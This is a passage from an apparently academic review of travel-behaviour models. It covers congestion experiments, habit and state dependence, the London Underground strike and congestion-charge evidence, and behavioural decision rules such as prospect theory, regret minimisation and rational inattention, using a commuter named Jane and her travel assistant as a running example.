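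Gisches and Rapoport repeated the test on a larger network with 180 students in ten groups. The basic version had four routes, and two free links added two more. In theory the links cut each player's profit from 100 points a round to 50. Players used the larger version for 60 rounds. In the last ten, about 15 or 16 of the 18 players in a typical group took one of the two new routes. They earned about 55 points. After the researchers removed the links, players earned more than 90.

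These averages again hid large differences between people. In one typical session, one player never changed route in 60 rounds on either network, while four others changed in almost every round.

Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2009), in *Network architecture and traffic flows*, also found that total traffic was close to equilibrium, but with some systematic deviations. They could explain the general pattern of these deviations with a simple model of learning from rewards.

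The experiments give conflicting evidence on whether better information helps. In the study by Selten and colleagues, players who saw the travel times on both routes switched somewhat less and earned more. In the Braess experiment, half the groups saw everyone's choices and the other half saw only the traffic on their own route. The less informed groups earned 11.3% more on the network with the extra links, partly because they were slower to converge on the bad equilibrium. They also earned 2.8% more on the basic network, which had no such equilibrium. Giving all users of a travel assistant better information therefore may not make them better off.

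### Learning from day to day

An equilibrium is a resting point, and day-to-day models add the process by which drivers get there. *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which fits language-model agents to route-choice data, describes the basic loop. Each driver chooses a route based on past experience, everyone's choices together determine the travel times, and each driver then observes her own result.

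One common way to model memory is exponential smoothing, the same kind of update as the assistant's running estimate of how likely Jane is to drive:

new perceived time = (1 − α) × old perceived time + α × today's time

Suppose Jane thinks her usual road takes 35 minutes and a back road takes 38. A crash on the usual road makes today's drive take 55 minutes. If α is 0.2, her estimate for the usual road rises to 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 55 = 39 minutes, so tomorrow she takes the back road. She then doesn't find out that the usual road is back to normal, so she stays on the back road as long as it keeps taking 38 minutes.

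If an app reports both times, her estimate for the usual road falls to 38.2 after one normal day and 37.6 after two, and she goes back to it. Selten and colleagues similarly suggest that players who saw only their own travel time switched more often because they sometimes had to try the other road to learn how long it took.

Many models also include an indifference band, the minimum time saving needed for a driver to switch routes. With a band of two minutes, Jane would have stayed on her usual road after the crash, because the back road seemed only one minute faster.

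Such bands make the prediction less precise. In Pigou's example with the half-hour toll, a band of six minutes makes any share between 40% and 60% on the short road stable. Where traffic ends up within that range depends on where it started. Zhu and Levinson cite research showing that if the band is wide enough, congestion pricing can make traffic worse.

The toll's effect also depends on how quickly drivers switch roads. Suppose the toll begins on a Monday, with everyone on the short road. Counting the toll as time, their trip is equivalent to 1.5 hours, so on Tuesday they all take the long road. The short road is now empty, and using it would mean only paying the toll, so on Wednesday they all go back. If this continues, the average trip takes an hour every day, and the toll saves no time. But if only a tenth of the drivers on the worse road switch each day, the short road's share falls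 to 48% by the eighth day and then swings between about 47% and 53%. The equilibrium is the same in both cases. An app that sends all its users to yesterday's faster road could cause everyone to switch back and forth, as in the first case.

Selten and colleagues used a different learning model to explain their players' behaviour. Each simulated driver has four strategies: take the main road, take the side road, switch after bad results, or switch after good ones. She picks each strategy with a probability proportional to its score, then adds the points she earns with it to that score. The scores start at 4, 3, 3 and 2. If she takes the main road in the first round and earns 10 points, its score rises to 14 out of a total of 22, so she has a 64% chance of picking it again.

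All the simulated drivers start with the same scores, but early luck pushes them towards different strategies. The model's average traffic, size of swings and amount of switching all fell within the range of the 12 real sessions. This is a good fit rather than a successful forecast, because the researchers tried 12,100 combinations of starting scores on the same data and only one met their standard.

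In *Route vs. Segment*, Mak, Gisches and Rapoport (2014) used a learning model that includes regret and inertia to explain how their players adjusted. Drivers' preferences do not change in any of these learning models.

### Do real drivers take the fastest route?

Zhu and Levinson put GPS devices in the cars of commuters around Minneapolis and St Paul in 2008 and got usable data from 143 of them. They compared 25,157 trips with the fastest available routes, which they calculated from the speeds of the same cars. Only 34% of trips followed the fastest route exactly. For trips between home and work, which tend to be longer and offer more alternatives, the share was 13.5%, and it rose only to 21.7% when routes that differed by up to 10% counted as the same.

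But most of these drivers lost little time. About half of all trips were within 30 seconds of the fastest route, and almost 90% were within five minutes. An indifference band would explain many of the small losses. A five-minute loss is harder to explain that way, since the average commute in the area took 24 minutes.

Some of the longer routes may not have been mistakes. The GPS data couldn't reveal a short stop to drop off a child, and drivers may care about tolls, traffic lights or scenery as well as time. A more detailed fixed objective could include those preferences, as it did for the Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The researchers had also recruited people likely to be affected by the reopening of a major bridge, so some drivers may still have been working out their best route.

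A later study of the same region, *Deviation between Actual and Shortest Travel Time Paths for Commuters* (2018), also found that most commuters took longer routes than they needed to. Older drivers strayed less from the fastest route, and people on longer trips strayed more.

These results seem to count against user equilibrium as a way to predict drivers' routes, but planners mostly use it to predict how much traffic each road will carry. Yildirimoglu and Kahraman (2018), in *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium*, checked both kinds of prediction with about 190,000 taxi trips in Shenzhen. They compared the taxis' real routes with the fastest routes in that day's traffic (as in a user equilibrium), the fastest routes on empty roads, and the routes that would minimise everyone's total travel time.

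| Routes compared with the real ones | Trips matched, within 10% | Variation in traffic across junctions explained |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest in that day's traffic | 38.2% | 89% |
| Fastest on empty roads | 37.6% | 75% |
| Best for total travel time | 26.3% | 60% |

Taking congestion into account hardly helped to predict individual trips, but it helped a lot to predict the traffic at each junction. This can happen because individual errors cancel out. If a model sends Jane over the north bridge and her neighbour over the south one, and they do the reverse, it gets both drivers' routes wrong but still counts the right number of cars on each bridge.

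The 89% figure somewhat overstates the theory's success. The researchers gave all three models the real start and end of every trip, which is why even the model that assumed empty roads did fairly well. They also measured the day's travel times instead of predicting them, so this was an easier test than forecasting the effect of a new road or toll. The drivers were also professionals, although in the laboratory studies the theory accurately predicted the average behaviour of students too.

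Accurate averages may be enough for a city estimating how much traffic a new bridge will carry. But Jane's assistant needs to predict whether she will try a new route after every bad morning or still be using the old one in a year, and the equilibrium doesn't help with this because it is the same in both cases.

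## How habit and experience change travel choices

Someone who drives to work every day may be doing so out of habit. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, quote the transport researcher Phil Goodwin, who wrote in 1977 that a traveller "does not carefully and deliberately calculate anew each morning" whether to take the car or the bus. Goodwin thought people mostly reconsider after a large change. If he was right, Jane's assistant needs to know how she travelled yesterday and last month, as well as what she would choose if she thought about it.

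In the learning models of route choice, a traveller's decision today depends on yesterday's travel time. Habit is a stronger kind of dependence, because yesterday's choice affects today's even if the trip went as she expected.

### A bonus for repeating the last trip

The simplest way to put habit into the logit rule is to add a bonus, κ, to whichever mode the person used last:

U(mode) = V(mode) + κ × (1 if she used it last time, 0 if she didn't) + ε

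This is a model of state dependence, in which a past choice affects the present one beyond what lasting tastes explain.

For example, a commuter might rate the bus 0.5 points above the car and gain 1.5 points from repeating her last choice. If she drove yesterday, the car is ahead by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, so she drives today with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1.0)), or 73%, and takes the bus with probability 27%. Then her car breaks down and she has to take the bus. The next morning the bus is ahead by 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0, so she takes it again with probability 88%, even though V has not changed.

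If 73 out of 100 drivers like her drive the next day, a logit model without the bonus would wrongly estimate that the car is better by ln(73/27), or 1.0 points. A planner using that estimate would place little value on giving them a free bus ride, because it would predict that 73% of them would drive the following morning, when the true figure is 12%.

With a longer record, the plain model errs in the other direction. Once the commuter has tried both modes, she settles into driving on about 31% of days. The plain model then estimates that the bus is better by 0.8 points, which is too high because it counts her habit of taking the bus as a preference for it.

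A bonus that depends only on the last trip is too simple to model Jane's choices. With these numbers, the chance of fifty drives in a row is less than one in a million. Raising the bonus to 5 makes such a run more likely than not, but then after a single bus trip she would take the bus again on the next trip with a probability above 99%, which is hard to believe.

A longer memory fixes this. Let h be a running average of how often she has used each mode, with a weight of 0.05 on the latest trip, and let the bonus be 5 × h. After months of driving and one bus trip, the probability that she drives the next day is still 98%. It falls to 62% after ten bus trips in a row (two weeks of commuting) and to 13% after twenty (four weeks).

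### Habit or lasting taste?

People who drove yesterday are much more likely to drive today than people who took the bus, but this alone doesn't show that habit is the cause. Heckman (1981) explained why in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, using coloured balls drawn from urns. In a travel version, each commuter draws a ball from her own urn every morning, drives if it is red, and puts it back. If some urns hold a larger share of red balls than others, yesterday's drivers are more likely to drive today, even though driving doesn't change what is in anyone's urn.

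Travel choice can be pictured as each person drawing a ball from their own urn every day, with red meaning that they drive. If all the urns have the same fixed mix, yesterday's draw doesn't help predict today's. If the mixes differ between people but never change, drivers tend to remain drivers because their urns contain more red balls. Heckman calls this spurious state dependence. True state dependence occurs when drawing a red ball adds more red balls to the urn. Each person's mix may also drift at random, whatever they draw. Past choices then help predict future ones, but older choices help less, which looks much like a fading habit.

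The spurious effect can be large. In the earlier example, two-thirds of commuters are car-lovers, who drive on 95% of days, and the rest are bus-lovers, who drive on 5%. None of them has any habit, so the true repetition bonus is zero. Yet 93% of the people who drove yesterday drive today, compared with 14% of those who took the bus. A researcher who assumed that everyone had the same tastes would estimate a bonus of about 2.2 points.

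Heckman studied married women's employment. Among women beyond their childbearing years, past work raised the chance of later work, but methods that controlled poorly for lasting differences between women greatly overstated the effect. The usual remedy is to follow the same people over time and give each person her own baseline. A simple version of this remedy can fail when tastes drift, and the unmeasured influences on women's choices did drift in Heckman's data.

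A forced disruption gives better evidence of habit because it changes how people travel for reasons unrelated to their tastes. If a strike makes some people who prefer driving take the bus for a week, and habit has no effect on their choices, they should return to driving on 95% of days as soon as the strike ends. If they drive less than similar people whom the strike didn't affect, the bus trips probably caused the change.

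Evidence of true state dependence wouldn't show that travellers' tastes had changed, because Heckman's definition covers any lasting effect of experience on preferences, prices or constraints. A week on the bus could teach a driver the timetable, give her a new routine or make her enjoy the ride.

### The London Underground strike

On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations at least part of the time. Larcom and colleagues used travel-card records to follow 18,113 commuters over four weeks. All of them took the Underground on every normal working morning and on at least one strike day. The researchers compared how disrupted and undisrupted commuters changed their travel between the weeks before the strike and the days after it.

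People who departed from their usual journey during the strike were 5.7 percentage points less likely than the others to make that journey afterwards. Among commuters who had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike, the share who had switched by 14 February was 5.4 points higher in the disrupted group.

Those figures may be too high because they count anyone who travelled differently during the strike as disrupted, including people who were about to change anyway. When the researchers counted only people whose usual first or last station had closed, which commuters could not control, the difference in switching was 2.6 points. Larcom and colleagues prefer the larger figure because the narrower definition misses people who change trains at a closed station. Both definitions have real flaws, so the effect is probably between the two estimates.

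The records also end six working days after stations reopened, a short period for judging whether a change lasted. The study kept only people who continued to use the Underground every working day, so it leaves out anyone who found during the strike that they preferred to cycle. It therefore measures changes of route better than changes of mode.

The evidence that commuters learned something is fairly strong. The Underground map distorts distances more in some areas than in others, and the strike's effect was generally larger where the distortion was worse. People who usually travelled on slow lines also seemed more likely to change. One commuter who found a new station during the strike alternated between it and the old one for a while, as if comparing them, before settling on the new one. The strike also lasted only two days, which is very little time to form a new habit.

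Habit may still explain why these commuters needed a strike to find a better route. Larcom and colleagues considered whether the commuters had sensibly decided that looking for one wasn't worth the trouble. They estimated the value of the time saved, assuming that the gain lasts four years, and concluded that trying one alternative for a single day would have to cost a commuter more than £380 to justify never trying it, which seems far too much. However, a commuter can't know the average gain in advance, and she may have expected the other routes to be worse. In the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* version, Larcom and colleagues conclude more cautiously that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

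### Free tickets for people who have just moved

Unlike a strike, a free ticket lets people choose whether to experiment. Gravert and Olsson Collentine (2020), in *When Nudges Aren’t Enough*, tested free travel offers with the public transport agency in Skåne, Sweden's southernmost county. They randomly divided 14,282 people who had recently moved to or within the county into three groups. One group could claim a travel card with two free weeks, and another could claim one with four. The third got the two-week offer with a message about how many of their neighbours used public transport, but the message made no difference.

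The researchers tracked the cards for eight months. The percentages and average trips in the table include everyone who received the offer.

| | Two free weeks | Four free weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed the card | 42.8% | 49.6% |
| Used it during the free period | 34.4% | 44.1% |
| Still used it after the summer | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Trips after the free period | 5.4 | 10.3 |

The last two rows are the evidence of lasting change, because by then people had to pay. The longer trial raised later use by about half and nearly doubled later trips. But the great majority of people in both groups weren't using the card after the summer, and trips fell sharply as soon as the free period ended. For most of them, the price clearly mattered more than any habit they had formed.

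Some of the gain also came from attracting more people at the start. Of the people who used the card during the free period, 10.9% in the two-week group and 12.8% in the four-week group still used it after the summer. If users in the four-week group had continued at the two-week group's rate, later use would have been 4.8% of everyone invited. The extra initial users therefore account for a little over half of the increase from 3.8% to 5.6%, and the rest is small enough that it could be chance.

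Gravert and Olsson Collentine nevertheless believe that the longer trial built habits. They separated lighter users from people who used the card at least twice a day in the first week, who probably travelled by public transport already. Among the lighter users, the four-week group was significantly more likely to keep using the card. A habit with a long memory would produce this result, but so could learning. The participants had all just moved, and many must have been unfamiliar with the buses near their new homes. Few needed an introduction to buses in general, though, because about 72% of people in the area already used public transport at least occasionally.

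The experiment can't show the effect of a free card compared with no card, because every group got an offer. The researchers also couldn't tell what happened to people who stopped using the card, some of whom may have bought a different one.

They chose movers because psychological research by Verplanken and colleagues suggests that a move "unfreezes" travel habits, since the old route no longer leads to work. The textbook chapter *Individual needs, opportunities and travel behaviour*, by Dijst, Rietveld and colleagues, likewise suggests that a new home or job may prompt people to change how they travel.

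A change in travel after a house move is weaker evidence of habit than a change after a strike, though, because moving also alters the distance to work, the nearest bus stop and the ease of parking. Even a person with no habits might change modes for those reasons. Some people choose a home near a station because they have already decided to give up driving. Everyone in the Swedish study had moved, so it doesn't show whether movers are easier to influence than other people. An experiment could test this by making the same offer to people who had recently moved and people who hadn't.

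### Congestion charges in Stockholm and New York

In Stockholm, attitudes to a congestion charge changed with experience. The city tested the charge in the first half of 2006. Most residents had opposed it beforehand, but in a referendum that September a majority of the city's voters chose to keep it.

One explanation is that people bring their attitudes into line with their behaviour. Dijst and colleagues describe a driver who is uncomfortable about driving because she thinks cars harm the environment. She can resolve the discomfort by driving less or by deciding that the harm is small, and changing her mind is usually easier. In the same way, someone who has started taking the train because of a charge may come to think the charge is a good idea.

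But voters could also have learned that the charge reduced traffic, without any change in what they wanted. And people can approve of a charge without enjoying the bus. A driver, for example, might vote for it because it clears the road for her.

New York began charging vehicles to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street in January 2025. The charge for most cars is $9 at peak times. The MTA, which runs much of the region's public transport, reported that 27 million fewer vehicles than normal entered the zone in the first year, a reduction of 11%. It estimated normal traffic from counts in October 2023, adjusted for the season, according to a Transportation Research Board presentation from June 2026.

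SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) compares the charge's second year with its first, using MTA records from the same cameras. Weekday entries were 3.4% lower from March to mid-September 2026 than in the same period of 2025. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell 7%, while those by taxis and for-hire cars rose 2%. Traffic has therefore not risen again as drivers got used to paying.

It is less clear whether traffic is faster. SparkyData reports that the city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds fell to 6.5 miles an hour, the lowest in its open records, while the state's figures show speeds rising by 4% in 2025. A study using Google Maps estimated that traffic moved about 11% faster than it would have without the toll. These results can all be correct because they cover different vehicles and hours, and only the last is an estimate of the toll's effect.

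As with a rise in parking prices, none of this requires a change in anyone's tastes. A logit model with no memory doesn't explain the further fall in the second year, because it would predict the whole response at once. The simple repetition bonus doesn't explain the delay either, because with the numbers used earlier, its effects almost disappear within ten trips. Slower adjustments, such as selling a car or changing jobs, might explain it, as might changes in the city unrelated to the toll.

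The cameras count vehicles rather than people, so they can't show which drivers stopped coming or how they travel now. Public transport use in the wider region rose by 1.1% between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, according to METRO Magazine's *Manhattan Congestion Relief Zone Sees Traffic Reduction* (2026). But public transport use was already recovering gradually, so former drivers don't necessarily explain the rise. Travel-card records like London's, linked to toll records, would be much better evidence.

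Opinion in New York seems to have moved as it did in Stockholm. Kessler wrote in *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap* (2026) that polls on the charge "almost immediately flipped". Kessler's organisation, Abundance New York, supports the charge, so this is not a neutral summary. If the change was that quick, learning is a more likely cause than new habits. Opponents had predicted that businesses would leave, and people could soon see whether that was happening.

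### The case for stable tastes

*Designing Transport for Humans, Not Econs*, an article in Behavioral Scientist, mocks transport planners for designing around an imaginary traveller who has stable preferences and an encyclopedic knowledge of timetables. The best defence of fixed preferences treats preferences as stable without assuming that travellers know every timetable.

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes do not change capriciously or differ much between people. They argued that when behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes, defined broadly to include the cost of information and the effect of skill. They regarded appeals to changing tastes as an excuse for ending an explanation too early.

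Their main example is a person who listens to more and more good music. It looks as though she is acquiring a taste for it. In their model, what she values is appreciation, M, which she produces from listening time, t, and skill, S:

M = M(t, S)

S grows with past listening, so each hour produces more appreciation than it used to. Because the same amount of appreciation now takes her less time, she consumes more of it. Her utility function over appreciation and everything else does not change.

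Stigler and Becker explain habit in a similar way. Gathering information and making decisions takes effort, so it can be sensible to repeat a choice for a while without reconsidering it. They describe a shopper who searches for a good price, then stays with the same seller as the deal slowly gets worse. If a search costs C, each purchase costs about p, and the deal worsens at a rate δ per purchase, the best number of purchases between searches is approximately:

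r = √(2C / δp)

For Jane, a drive costs about $10, with $7 for time and $3 for fuel. Suppose that comparing her options properly would take $20 worth of time and bother, and that driving gets worse relative to the best alternative by 0.1%, or $0.01, per trip. Then r = √(40 / 0.01), or about 63 trips. She should reconsider roughly once every three months, so fifty drives in a row could be rational even if her utility includes no bonus for repetition.

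The theory also predicts that a brief change in prices won't alter behaviour much, because new ways of doing things aren't worth learning for a few days. After a permanent change, young people should adapt more than old people with identical tastes, since they have more years to benefit from what they learn. A city could test the prediction about age by comparing how drivers of different ages respond to a new toll, if it accounts for differences in income and health.

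The London evidence partly supports the theory that tastes are stable. Commuters changed routes most where the map was most misleading, so better information explains the change well without any change in tastes. But if the £380 estimate is even roughly right, they had searched much less than is optimal under the formula, so people can have stable tastes without pursuing them very efficiently.

### When experience changes the taste itself

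Other economists and psychologists treat preferences as endogenous, meaning that experience, institutions or policy can shape them. Heckman mentions psychological models in which working changes a woman's preferences and makes her more inclined to work. In a travel version, Jane could start out placing no value on reading on the bus, then value it 0.5 points more after each ride. If the bus initially scores −38 and the car −35, she prefers the bus after seven rides, when its score reaches −34.5.

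Stigler and Becker could explain the same choices by assuming that Jane has always liked reading on her way to work, and that each ride adds 0.5 points by making her better at reading on a bus.

Stigler and Becker acknowledged that their thesis can't be proved directly, and wanted economists to judge it by how useful it is. They argued that changing tastes can be used to explain any behaviour, whereas explanations based on prices and incomes are limited by rules, such as that people buy less of something when its price rises. This is a good reason to look for a cost or a missing fact before concluding that tastes have changed, but it is a much weaker reason when nobody can measure the skill in question.

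A planner can use part of their argument without settling the dispute. The state in an MDP can include Jane's recent trips, what she knows about the timetable and how practised she is at reading on the bus. A reward function over these states can stay fixed even as her behaviour changes a lot.

To choose between the two explanations of Jane's behaviour, a researcher would need to look beyond her commute. If she has become better at reading in a moving vehicle, she should also start to enjoy reading on trains and as a passenger in a friend's car, but she might not if she has grown fond of that bus ride.

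## Other decision rules from behavioural economics and psychology

Stigler and Becker kept tastes stable by adding skills and search costs to the explanation. Behavioural economists and psychologists more often change the rule that turns tastes into choices. Mohan and colleagues turned to behavioural economics for something better than game models with fixed objectives, but most of its rules also have fixed objectives and are just more complex than the logit rule.

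### Prospect theory and the uncertain journey

Suppose Jane can drive to work by either of two roads. The steady road always takes 35 minutes. The variable road takes 30 minutes on half of all mornings and 40 on the rest. If every extra minute bothers her equally, she has no reason to prefer either road.

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, makes her choice depend on a reference point, the level against which she counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. If she arrives x minutes sooner than her reference point, the value is:

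v(x) = x^α for a gain, and −λ(−x)^α for a loss

With α below 1, each extra minute matters less than the one before. *The Design and Analysis of a Mobility Game*, a 2022 paper on travel choices, gives the example of a traveller who can easily tell a one-hour trip from a two-hour trip but may not notice the difference between 18 and 19 hours. With λ above 1, a loss matters more than an equal gain, which economists call loss aversion.

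With α = 0.8 and λ = 2, Jane's choice of road depends on how long she expected the drive to take:

| Reference point | Value of steady road | Value of variable road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 3.6 | 3.2 | Steady |
| 35 minutes | 0 | −1.8 | Steady |
| 30 minutes | −7.2 | −6.3 | Variable |

A driver who allowed 40 minutes for the trip sees the steady road as a sure gain and takes it. If she had hoped for 30 minutes, she would see the same road as a sure loss and take the less predictable road to try to avoid that loss.

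The 1992 version also replaces probabilities with decision weights. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models*, use this common formula:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With their value of γ, 0.74, a 5% chance counts as about 10%, and a 90% chance as about 81%. Suppose Jane's reference point is 35 minutes and her usual road takes exactly that, except that on 5% of mornings a crash makes it 65. A back road always takes 36.5 minutes, which is the usual road's average. If she weights the crash by its true probability of 5%, the risk counts as a loss of 1.5 points and the sure delay as a loss of 2.8, so she takes the usual road. If she uses the decision weight of about 10%, the risk counts as a loss of 3.0 points, so she takes the back road.

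Researchers usually estimate these parameters from surveys. *Human Behavioral Models Using Utility Theory and Prospect Theory* (2022) describes a survey in which passengers compared a shared ride with a private ride and public transport. The shared ride's travel time was uncertain, while the other two were treated as certain. The samples can be small. Han and colleagues mention a study of part-time postgraduates and another with 160 usable records from the Washington area. Their own estimates add little evidence about people because they come from travellers simulated by a language model.

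The reference point is harder to determine than the parameters. Modellers have used the travel time on an empty road, the time a traveller budgets, and the shortest or average time between two places. *A Study of an Atomic Mobility Game With Uncertainty Under Prospect Theory* (2023) instead uses the level of traffic beyond which travellers will not tolerate more delay. Changing the reference point can reverse the prediction, as in the example of Jane's two roads, so a modeller who sets it after seeing the data can explain either choice.

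Averaging people's expectations, as Han and colleagues do, can also produce wrong predictions. If half the drivers expect 30 minutes and half expect 40, the average is 35, and the model predicts that everyone will take the steady road, even though half of them would take the variable one based on their own reference points. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking each survey respondent how long she expects the trip to take before showing her the options.

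*Thresholds in choice behaviour and the size of travel time savings* (2014) notes that prospect theory can explain evidence that people value each minute less when the time saving is small, if sensitivity falls off faster for money than for time. The evidence seems to conflict with the theory because the theory makes people most sensitive to small differences from the reference point. But suppose the value of a time saving is proportional to minutes to the power 0.9, and the pain of paying is proportional to dollars to the power 0.6. Someone who would pay 10 cents to save one minute would then pay $3.16 to save ten, or about 32 cents per minute.

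The function v stays fixed, and only the reference point changes. An assistant could therefore change Jane's choice of road by telling her to expect 40 minutes instead of 30, without changing the roads or her attitude to gains and losses.

### Regret and the middle option

Random regret minimisation starts from comparisons between the options themselves. Chorus (2010), in *A New Model of Random Regret Minimization*, assumes that people compare each option with every other one, attribute by attribute, and try to avoid the comparisons they would lose. The regret of option i is:

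R(i) = Σ over other options j, Σ over attributes m, of ln(1 + exp(bₘ(xⱼₘ − xᵢₘ)))

Here x is the level of an attribute, such as minutes or euros, and b is its weight, which is negative for things people dislike. The price term is close to the weighted price difference if option j is much cheaper than i, and close to zero if j is much more expensive. A large price disadvantage therefore adds much more regret than an equally large advantage removes. The logit rule then turns regret into probabilities, with −R in place of utility.

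Suppose three routes take 24, 32 and 40 minutes and cost €6, €4 and €2. Let b be −0.1 per minute and −0.4 per euro. These values are close to the estimates in *Fitting mixed logit random regret minimization models using maximum simulated likelihood* (Zhu, Gutiérrez-Vargas and Vandebroek, 2023), which are based on 106 people who each made ten choices among three routes. If these were utility weights, every route would score −4.8 and get a third of travellers. Under regret minimisation, the middle route gets 43% and the other two get 28% each.

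The middle route gains because it is never much worse than another route on either time or cost. It takes 8 minutes longer than the fast route and costs €2 more than the cheap one. By comparison, the fast route costs €4 more than the cheap one, and the cheap route takes 16 minutes longer than the fast one.

Without the cheap route, travellers would split equally between the fast and middle routes. Adding the cheap route gives the middle route about three travellers for every two on the fast one, whereas under the plain logit rule the ratio would stay at one to one. Chorus also shows that the regret model is identical to the logit rule when there are only two options, so it adds nothing to a model of Jane's choice between car and bus until a third option appears. In the regret model, her evaluation of the bus depends on the other options available, even though her weights stay fixed.

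Chorus compared the model with a plain logit on four sets of data, fitting about two-thirds of the choices and predicting the rest. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit, and the last two columns give the average probability that each model assigned to the options people chose in the held-out data:

| Choice | Log-likelihood, utility | Log-likelihood, regret | Held-out probability, utility | Held-out probability, regret |
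|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode and route | −211 | −209 | 0.558 | 0.564 |
| Travel information service | −818 | −822 | 0.535 | 0.537 |
| Car park | −406 | −405 | 0.232 | 0.232 |
| Shopping centre | −1514 | −1510 | 0.224 | 0.227 |

These differences are tiny, but the estimated importance of the attributes differed more. In the shopping data, floor space for groceries mattered about twice as much relative to the other attributes in the regret model as in the utility model.

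A later review, *Random Regret Minimization for consumer choice modeling* (Chorus, van Cranenburgh and Dekker, 2014), found much the same across 43 published comparisons, most of them about transport. The regret model fitted significantly better in 15, the utility model in another 15, and 13 were ties. Almost all the differences were small. The regret model tended to do better for difficult or important decisions, such as which type of car to buy, and the utility model for leisure activities and drivers' routes. Hybrid models, which apply regret to some attributes and utility to others, beat both pure models in about two-thirds of the cases where researchers tried them.

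The review's lead author invented the regret model, but the tied result hardly favours that model. A more serious limitation is that only five of the 43 comparisons used real choices, and nearly all of them tested regret against the simplest kind of utility model. *An empirical comparison of travel choice models* discusses two other ways to model a liking for middling options. One adds a variable counting the attributes on which an option falls in between. Evidence that people favour compromises therefore does not by itself show that they are avoiding regret. *Issues in the specification of regret-only choice models*, part of a dispute among researchers who use such models, concedes that there are still "many non-believers".

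Differences between people can matter more than whether a model uses regret or utility. When Zhu and colleagues let the weight on travel time vary from person to person, the log-likelihood of their regret model improved from −1118 to −771. The first participant in their data chose the slowest and cheapest route in each of the first four questions listed, or the cheapest available when there were ties. A model with one set of weights for everyone will predict such a person's choices badly, whichever decision rule it uses.

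### Present bias and the season ticket

On Sunday evening, Jane plans to leave early the next day to avoid the traffic. On Monday morning, she stays in bed. Economists often describe this kind of reversal with the beta-delta formula:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is what she experiences now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are what she experiences in later periods. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts each further period. The factor β, also below 1, further discounts everything that isn't happening now. If β equals 1, the formula reduces to ordinary exponential discounting, and her plans don't reverse merely because time passes.

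Suppose a traveller who leaves early loses 5 points of comfort at once and gains 6 points later in the day. Let β be 0.8 and δ be 1, since the time span is so short. On Sunday, the loss and the gain both lie in the future, so the plan is worth 0.8 × (6 − 5) = 0.8 points. On Monday morning, the loss is immediate and only the gain is discounted, so the plan is worth 0.8 × 6 − 5 = −0.2 points.

Jane can fail to buy a monthly bus pass for the same reason. The pass costs $70 today and will save her 40 fares of $2, starting tomorrow. The $80 saving feels like $64, so she doesn't buy the pass, although a week ago she would have agreed to buy it today. This example is less convincing than the early start, because someone with a credit card or savings may not feel the cost on the day they pay.

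Sales figures alone can't show whether present bias is common among commuters. Behavioral Scientist reports that season-ticket sales in the United Kingdom fell by 17% from 2016 to 2019 while rail use rose by 2.8%. But if Jane works from home one day a week, her 32 fares a month cost $64, less than the pass, so she is right not to buy it.

General experiments on delayed rewards give more direct evidence. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) reanalysed one in which people showed decreasing impatience, meaning that a given delay bothered them less the further in the future it began. The analysis favoured hyperbolic discounting, a smoother formula that can produce similar reversals. It doesn't show how strongly such impatience affects travel.

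Jane ranks the same two options differently on Sunday and Monday, even though the formula and both factors stay the same. An assistant therefore has to decide which ranking to act on. It can let her commit to her plan on Sunday, or ask her on Monday and act on her wish to stay in bed.

### Rational inattention

Jane may also drive because she didn't check the alternatives. In models of rational inattention, gathering information takes effort, and people gather only as much as they think is worthwhile. The standard version assumes that she maximises her expected utility minus c for each unit of information, where a unit is a fixed reduction in her uncertainty. The solution is a logit rule with a default built in:

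P(i) = P₀(i)e^(V(i)/c) / Σⱼ P₀(j)e^(V(j)/c)

P₀(i) is how often she chooses option i across all mornings. It reflects what she expects before she checks anything.

Suppose she drives on 90% of mornings overall, and roadworks today make the bus 1 point better than driving. If c is 1, she still drives with probability 77%. If an app cuts c to 0.25 for the day, the probability falls to 14%. If the app kept c that low, her default would also gradually change.

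This default is hard to distinguish from a liking for cars in a travel log. With c = 1, odds of nine to one have the same effect as adding ln 9, or 2.2 points, to the car's utility. An automatic alert about roadworks could help separate the two explanations, because it could get Jane onto the bus if she is inattentive but won't change her choice if she already knows about the roadworks and likes driving that much.

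Hawkins and Armantalab point out that rational inattention keeps the structure of a random utility model. Jane's attention varies with the cost of information, while her objective stays the same. Judging by the London strike, though, information costs probably aren't the only reason people fail to explore.

### Goals that depend on context

Goal pursuit theory comes closest to modelling a changing objective. As Hawkins and Armantalab describe it, people have several goals, and the situation determines which are active. Hedonic goals concern feeling good, and for a commuter might include comfort and independence. Gain goals concern resources such as time and money. Normative goals concern acting as one should, or as others expect, and here they mention the stigma of bus travel in the United States and a preference in Germany for trains for environmental reasons.

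One of the models they describe adds goals to the utility of option k:

U(k) = V(k) + Σ over goals g of θ(g, k) × f(w(g)) × ξ(g, k) + ε

ξ measures how well the option serves the goal, w measures the goal's importance, and θ scales the effect. The function f(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λw)) runs from 0 to 1, so an unimportant goal has almost no effect however well an option serves it.

In the earlier example, V was −1.0 for Jane's car and −1.5 for her bus. Suppose the bus serves her environmental goal (ξ = 1), the car doesn't (ξ = 0), θ = 2 and λ = 1. On an ordinary morning w is −2, which raises the bus's utility by 0.24 and gives her a 57% chance of driving. After a conversation about the climate, w rises to 1. The increase is 1.46 instead, and her chance of driving falls to 28%.

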